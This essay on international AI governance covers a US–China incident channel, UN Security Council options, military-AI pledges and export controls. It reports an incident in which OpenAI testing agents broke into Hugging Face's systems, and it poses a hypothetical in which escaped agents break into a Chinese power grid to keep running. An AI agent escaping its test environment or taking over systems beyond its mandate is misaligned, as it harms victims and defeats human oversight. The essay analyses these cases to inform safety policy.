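For open-weight models, a limit on capabilities has to apply before publication, and it has to cover every developer able to reach the forbidden capability. A country outside a missile treaty adds only its own missiles to the world's stock, but a developer outside an AI agreement can hand its model to everyone. If ten developers could build such a model, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

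1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent.

Safeguards on closed models alone would delay wider access to dangerous abilities only by the months it takes open models to catch up. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone else got the same abilities, but in July the safeguards prevented defenders from doing this. A sensible rule for hacking abilities might give vetted defenders access first and allow publication once they had had time to fix the flaws, though there may never be a safe time to publish models that could help people make biological weapons.

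Open models make incident reporting harder as well. Delangue wants companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. OpenAI could supply these for the July incident because the agents ran on its own systems. If someone runs a downloaded model on a private server, its developer has no trace to share and may never learn of the incident.

Governments could not expect much help from either superpower in restricting the publication of open models. Fu promotes open-source models as a way to share AI with poorer countries, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encourages American companies to publish open-weight models. If the two governments left these models out of a first agreement, it would place limits on closed models that their open competitors could soon exceed.

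### Washington and Beijing by December

The day after the hearing, Trump received Xi in Washington, and the two governments made a narrow deal on AI incidents. Trump's public tone then softened. On 14 September he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

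Trump has changed how he talks about the danger more than what he is willing to do about it. Voluntary testing and the companies' September accord both count as careful management without robust regulation, and Kratsios could have given the same speech in December. But an agreement that restrained China equally would meet the condition Trump attached to guardrails. That puts him closer to Amodei than his rejection of global control suggests, but only if someone can verify that China is complying.

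On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If the standards cover development as well as products on sale, they could apply to the kind of internal testing that went wrong at OpenAI. The agency has yet to settle the details that will determine how much the standards restrain Chinese laboratories.

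That month Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, but it weakens the argument that Chinese leaders see warnings about loss of control only as an American ploy, and it makes it easier for Chinese officials to raise the subject themselves.

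The two governments continued to disagree about the UN. At another council debate on 24 November, Fu called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology worldwide and warned against stretching the concept of national security to justify technological barriers, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

### What the council can do when its permanent members disagree

A binding decision needs nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, such as whether to hold a meeting, so France could put AI on the agenda even if the United States objected. The council can also question experts and draw attention to a danger, but even a formal statement by its president requires the consent of all fifteen members. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the September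 meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development.

The veto has defeated this kind of plan before, which Barrot's atomic comparison leaves out. When governments first tried to control atomic energy through the UN, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946, which would have removed the permanent members' veto over punishments for violators. The IAEA's founders avoided the veto by writing the agency's statute at a separate conference in 1956.

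Permanent members can also end monitoring they once approved. From 2009 a panel of UN experts reported on violations of the sanctions against North Korea. The panel's mandate needed regular renewal, and Russia ended it by vetoing the renewal in March 2024. If the council ever created a body to monitor AI, council members would do well to give it a mandate with no expiry date, so that ending it would take a new decision.

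The council can do much more when the permanent members share a fear. In April 2004, after investigators had exposed a Pakistani scientist's black market in nuclear technology, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution orders every country to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. No parliament had to ratify it before it took effect. A committee reviews each country's laws, but it cannot punish governments that do too little.

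A similar resolution could require every country to make its developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge, and to test open models before they are published. This is probably the best use of the council for AI. It would carry out part of Amodei's first request, and each country would still write its own law, as Kratsios and Repkin want. But the Trump administration might see a UN order as the drift towards global governance that Kratsios warned against. Poorer countries might also object, as some did in 2004, to fifteen governments making law for the rest.

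No country has a veto in the General Assembly, and all 193 members have a vote, but on matters like this it can only make recommendations. It set up Bengio's panel and the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the secretary-general, António Guterres, told the November debate that countries should use the two bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. He also wants them to work towards a framework with independent oversight. The panel could at least give governments the same evidence to argue from, which would help the many that cannot test a model themselves.

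Countries that tire of waiting for the great powers can write a treaty without them. When UN talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s, a group of governments negotiated a ban outside the UN process and agreed on the text in Oslo in 1997. Most countries have joined, though China, Russia and the United States have not. Norway, Finland and their partners could try the same with AI. But many of the countries that banned landmines had been using or making them, whereas most frontier models come from the United States and China. Like the European Union, the partners would have little say over what American and Chinese companies train at home.

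## The US–China incident channel and the pledge on military decisions

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments would reach companies that a treaty among smaller countries could not. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump took a small first step by agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI. Two months later in Shenzhen, according to the American account, they also agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions. Neither agreement limits what a country may build.

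### What each government announced

The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, as the summit ended. It announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry made the same two promises in almost the same words. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the ministry's statement filled one page and gave few details.

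The clearest difference is over the name. The fact sheet says both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese ministry still calls it artificial intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference in wording could matter once officials draft a definition of an incident, because no incident so far has involved superintelligence as researchers use the term.

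The leaders also described the talks differently. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Asked whether a two-country dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesman said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The two governments' accounts of the leaders' May summit in Beijing had also differed. Both claimed "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, according to Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations.

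Accounts differ on whether the dialogue has begun. Beijing confirmed after the May summit that the two governments would hold formal talks on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the first had taken place a few days earlier, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the American government, calls the November talks the first. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported.

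The Taiwanese news site UDN then gave 27 November as the date of the next round. By 5 December neither government appeared to have published an account of it. The commerce ministry had been quicker with a new trade council, announcing its first meeting and the subjects discussed the day after the meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). So the September session is the only round that an official statement clearly confirms, though Trump and Xi discussed AI in person on 19 November.

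That session was part of the trade talks. UDN reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. Both have direct access to their presidents and already meet often, which helps. But neither runs a cybersecurity agency or an army, and the arrangement ties AI safety to a trade truce that the two governments have extended only until 10 January 2027.

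### What a notification system has to settle

Incident notification is a confidence-building measure in which states or companies report dangerous AI events to one another. It is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other "a deliberate attack was not underway".

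The two governments must first agree on what counts as an incident. Bessent has mentioned runaway agents and private groups gaining dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. Earlier talks concerned incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). National security would be a poor threshold, because each government decides for itself what threatens its security. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash.

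Public health offers a better method. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that learns of an outbreak asks four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, it must notify the World Health Organization. An AI version might ask these instead:

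1. Has the system caused serious harm, or could it soon?
2. Did it act outside what its operator intended?
3. Could it reach computers in the other country?
4. Could the other government take it for an attack?

The Hugging Face break-in would have qualified on the second and third questions before the agents had touched a single Chinese computer.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government can warn only about incidents it knows of, and the developer usually knows first. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Since November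 2025, China has required operators of critical networks to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. If Washington relied on California's normal deadline, its warning could arrive two weeks after a company discovered the problem.

Even a short reporting deadline may achieve little if it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. In July OpenAI did not realise what its agents were doing until six days after Hugging Face had locked them out, so a 24-hour rule would have produced a warning a week after the victim had stopped the attack. The channel therefore needs to carry questions as well as warnings, so that a victim's government can ask "is this yours?" and get an answer within hours. The question would also prompt the developer to search its records.

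Reports need protection too, or nobody will send them. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reports it quickly. Two governments could similarly promise not to publish each other's reports or use them to justify sanctions. That promise would be much harder to keep after a blackout in a large city than after a near miss.

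### What earlier arrangements achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in translation. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular accounts, because written messages are harder to misunderstand and leave time to think. The governments first made serious use of it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American planes flying towards the area were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

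A 1971 agreement added a duty to report incidents, which the hotline had lacked, and is closer to what an AI channel needs. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. Applied to AI, the second promise would require a government to shut down an escaped agent as well as report the escape.

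The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet ships behaved near each other. In the 1960s, their warships had shadowed each other so closely that an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in 1967. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles, and introduced signals for announcing manoeuvres. Officers from both navies met privately every year to review incidents. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far fewer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release. This exchange could lead to similar rules for AI, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on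 a network connected to the internet.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, only five months after the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Members of the convention, including the United States and China, must report without delay any accident at a civilian nuclear site whose radiation could significantly affect another country. They must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, the expected course of the release and the measurements taken. They may mark information as confidential.

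The convention created working contact points and a common list of what to report, but it cannot force a government to report an accident. In autumn 2017 monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident, and no country reported one. The detectors at least showed that something had happened, whereas an AI agent that escapes and causes no visible damage might leave nothing for other countries to detect. An AI agreement would therefore depend even more on honest reporting. The convention also lets governments decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar exception for AI would leave out the military systems whose mistakes could be the most dangerous.

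Crisis lines with China have worked less well for the United States than the one with the Soviet Union. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, it took hours for Chinese officials to answer the American ambassador's calls. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's Asia coordinator, complained that the existing hotlines had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room. In September 2026 the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They have not said whether a warning about a military AI system would go through their militaries or their trade officials.

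### If an American agent attacked a Chinese power company

Suppose an American laboratory is testing AI hacking agents, and some of them get onto the internet and break into a Chinese power company to find computers on which to continue their task. Engineers in China see commands arriving from American addresses, find that the intruders can reach the controls of several substations, and tell their government.

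At this point the Chinese government cannot know whether it is dealing with an accident, criminals or preparation for war. The laboratory may not know anything is wrong. If China asks through the channel, American officials have to find the right company, get it to search its records and stop the agents, and decide how much to tell Beijing.

| What the United States could report | Why China needs it | Why the United States might hold it back |
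|---|---|---|
| The agents are American and nobody ordered the attack | To avoid treating it as an act of war | China could demand compensation or publish the admission |
| The internet addresses and stolen passwords the agents are using | To lock them out | They could reveal other victims |
| The software flaw that let the agents in | To repair it | American spies may be using the same flaw |
| A full record of what the agents did | To find back doors they left behind | It could expose the model's abilities and the company's methods |

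China has secrets to protect as well. To help the laboratory find the right agents, China would have to say which systems they entered and when. The United States would then learn where the Chinese grid is vulnerable, how quickly China notices intruders, and perhaps which flaws it has not yet fixed. A government worried about this might prefer to disconnect the substations without reporting the incident.

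What the message contains matters more than how fast it travels. Suppose that Chinese officials initially see a 30 percent chance of a deliberate attack. They think that American officials would deny responsibility after 90 percent of real accidents, and after 50 percent of deliberate attacks. Once they receive a denial, the chance of a deliberate attack is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19 percent.

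A bare denial therefore leaves most of the suspicion in place. If the message also includes the addresses and passwords that would let China end the intrusion, a real attacker would be much less willing to send it. If only 10 percent of attackers would send it, the chance that the intrusion is an attack falls to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and a clever attacker might give up one group of agents to hide another. But the example shows why the two governments should agree in advance on a short list of technical details for the first message. Otherwise, officials will want to clear each item with their lawyers and intelligence agencies during a crisis.

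Blame is another difficulty. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, "rather than a group of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face affair, according to Now Finance, a Hong Kong site. This helps separate a company's negligence from a government's intentions, but a Chinese victim might still expect Washington to pay. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor crashed in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed, without admitting liability. A similar arrangement would make it less risky to report an accident promptly.

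If the agents came from a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have another reason to stay quiet. In November Bessent said that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, which he called dangerous (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). His statement gives Chinese officials reason to fear that Washington would respond to an honest report with new export controls. It also overlooks the year's best-documented attack, which came from OpenAI's models.

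### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. According to Frudd, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

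The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The claim that the two leaders agreed on a rule for their armies, rather than a general sentiment, therefore rests on the US account alone.

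Bessent's words can be read in two ways. A rule for "any military decisions" would cover automatic guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's approval, because waiting for approval would take too long. A rule for "major" actions would not cover such weapons, but someone would have to define "major". A missile strike on a foreign capital clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a cyberattack on a port does, or a thousand small drone strikes that together decide a battle.

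"Involved" is just as vague. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If software proposes 1,000 targets and an officer approves them all in an hour, each gets an average of 3.6 seconds of attention. The officer is involved, but the software has made most of the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the rules say which decisions belong to people. He added that the Chinese army wants AI partly to act faster than its enemies. Any pause for human thought would reduce that speed.

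The two armies also use different definitions. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which people can satisfy by designing and launching a weapon that later picks its own targets. In 2018 China proposed to the UN a narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that covered only those that nobody could switch off once they had started. Each government could keep the Shenzhen promise by its own definition and still believe that the other was breaking it. The shared definition that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed in September would address this directly.

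TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A visiting inspector might confirm that a weapon has an approval button, but a later software update could remove it. Records of who approved which strike would be better evidence, but an army would be especially reluctant to show them to a rival. Meanwhile, both countries are automating their militaries. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Two Senate bills from June meant to preserve human accountability in the American armed forces have not passed.

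In November 2024, at an earlier Asia-Pacific summit in Peru, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, affirming that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the Shenzhen promise, it appeared in an official White House statement, which the Slovak newspaper Pravda quoted in *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. It was also easier to understand, since launching a nuclear weapon is a single decision that very few people can make. But it included no way to check compliance, and Pravda observed at the time that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The two governments published no shared definition or inspection plan in the next two years.

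The nuclear promise probably holds anyway, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Leaders have less reason to keep humans in control in conventional fighting, where an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. An American or Chinese officer who wanted to obey the Shenzhen understanding would not currently know what to do differently. It could still be useful if the two governments used the dialogue to turn it into a written list of specific actions, starting with attacks on nuclear command systems.

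### Export controls on both sides

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new steps also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Renting had been a way round the rules, because a developer in China can run its code in a data centre abroad without importing chips. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own.

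On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that exporters would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Depending on the final text, licensing could give Beijing a chance to test a powerful open-weight model before its developer releases it worldwide. No American rule currently requires developers to give the government that chance.

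Anthropic made the case for American controls in May. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it more influence over Chinese practice. Anthropic also expects a close race to make companies on both sides release models with less testing, and governments reluctant to regulate them. It cites a study which found that tighter controls could give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, and thinks they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The two figures fit together fairly well. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, an elevenfold advantage in computing is worth

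log 11 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years,

or about 16 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that does not make the calculation wrong.

The opposing view is that controls destroy the trust an agreement needs and encourage China to do without American technology. According to Asia Times (2026), the consensus among Chinese commentators in July was that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Some thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. Low orders for the H200 give the self-sufficiency argument some support, and they also suggest that permission to buy more of these chips would not be worth much to China as a concession.

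Events since September fit neither view well. China agreed to the incident channel and met Trump in Shenzhen while American controls were in force and tightening, so the controls have not prevented modest cooperation, but there is little sign that they caused it. As with NATO's missiles in the 1980s, a restriction gives bargaining power only to a government prepared to lift it, and Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests a different connection, telling AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable about approving talks. If so, the lead has made Washington more willing to talk, but that does not show that it has made Beijing more willing to accept limits. Chan still considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

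Distrust may do more damage when the channel is needed in a crisis. China has often suspended contacts to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and broke off talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, kept up their yearly meetings on incidents at sea after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, when Washington was cutting most other ties. Naval officers ran those meetings with little publicity, and the meetings were not tied to a trade deal. The AI channel currently depends on two trade negotiators, and their governments have not promised to keep it open if the truce collapses.
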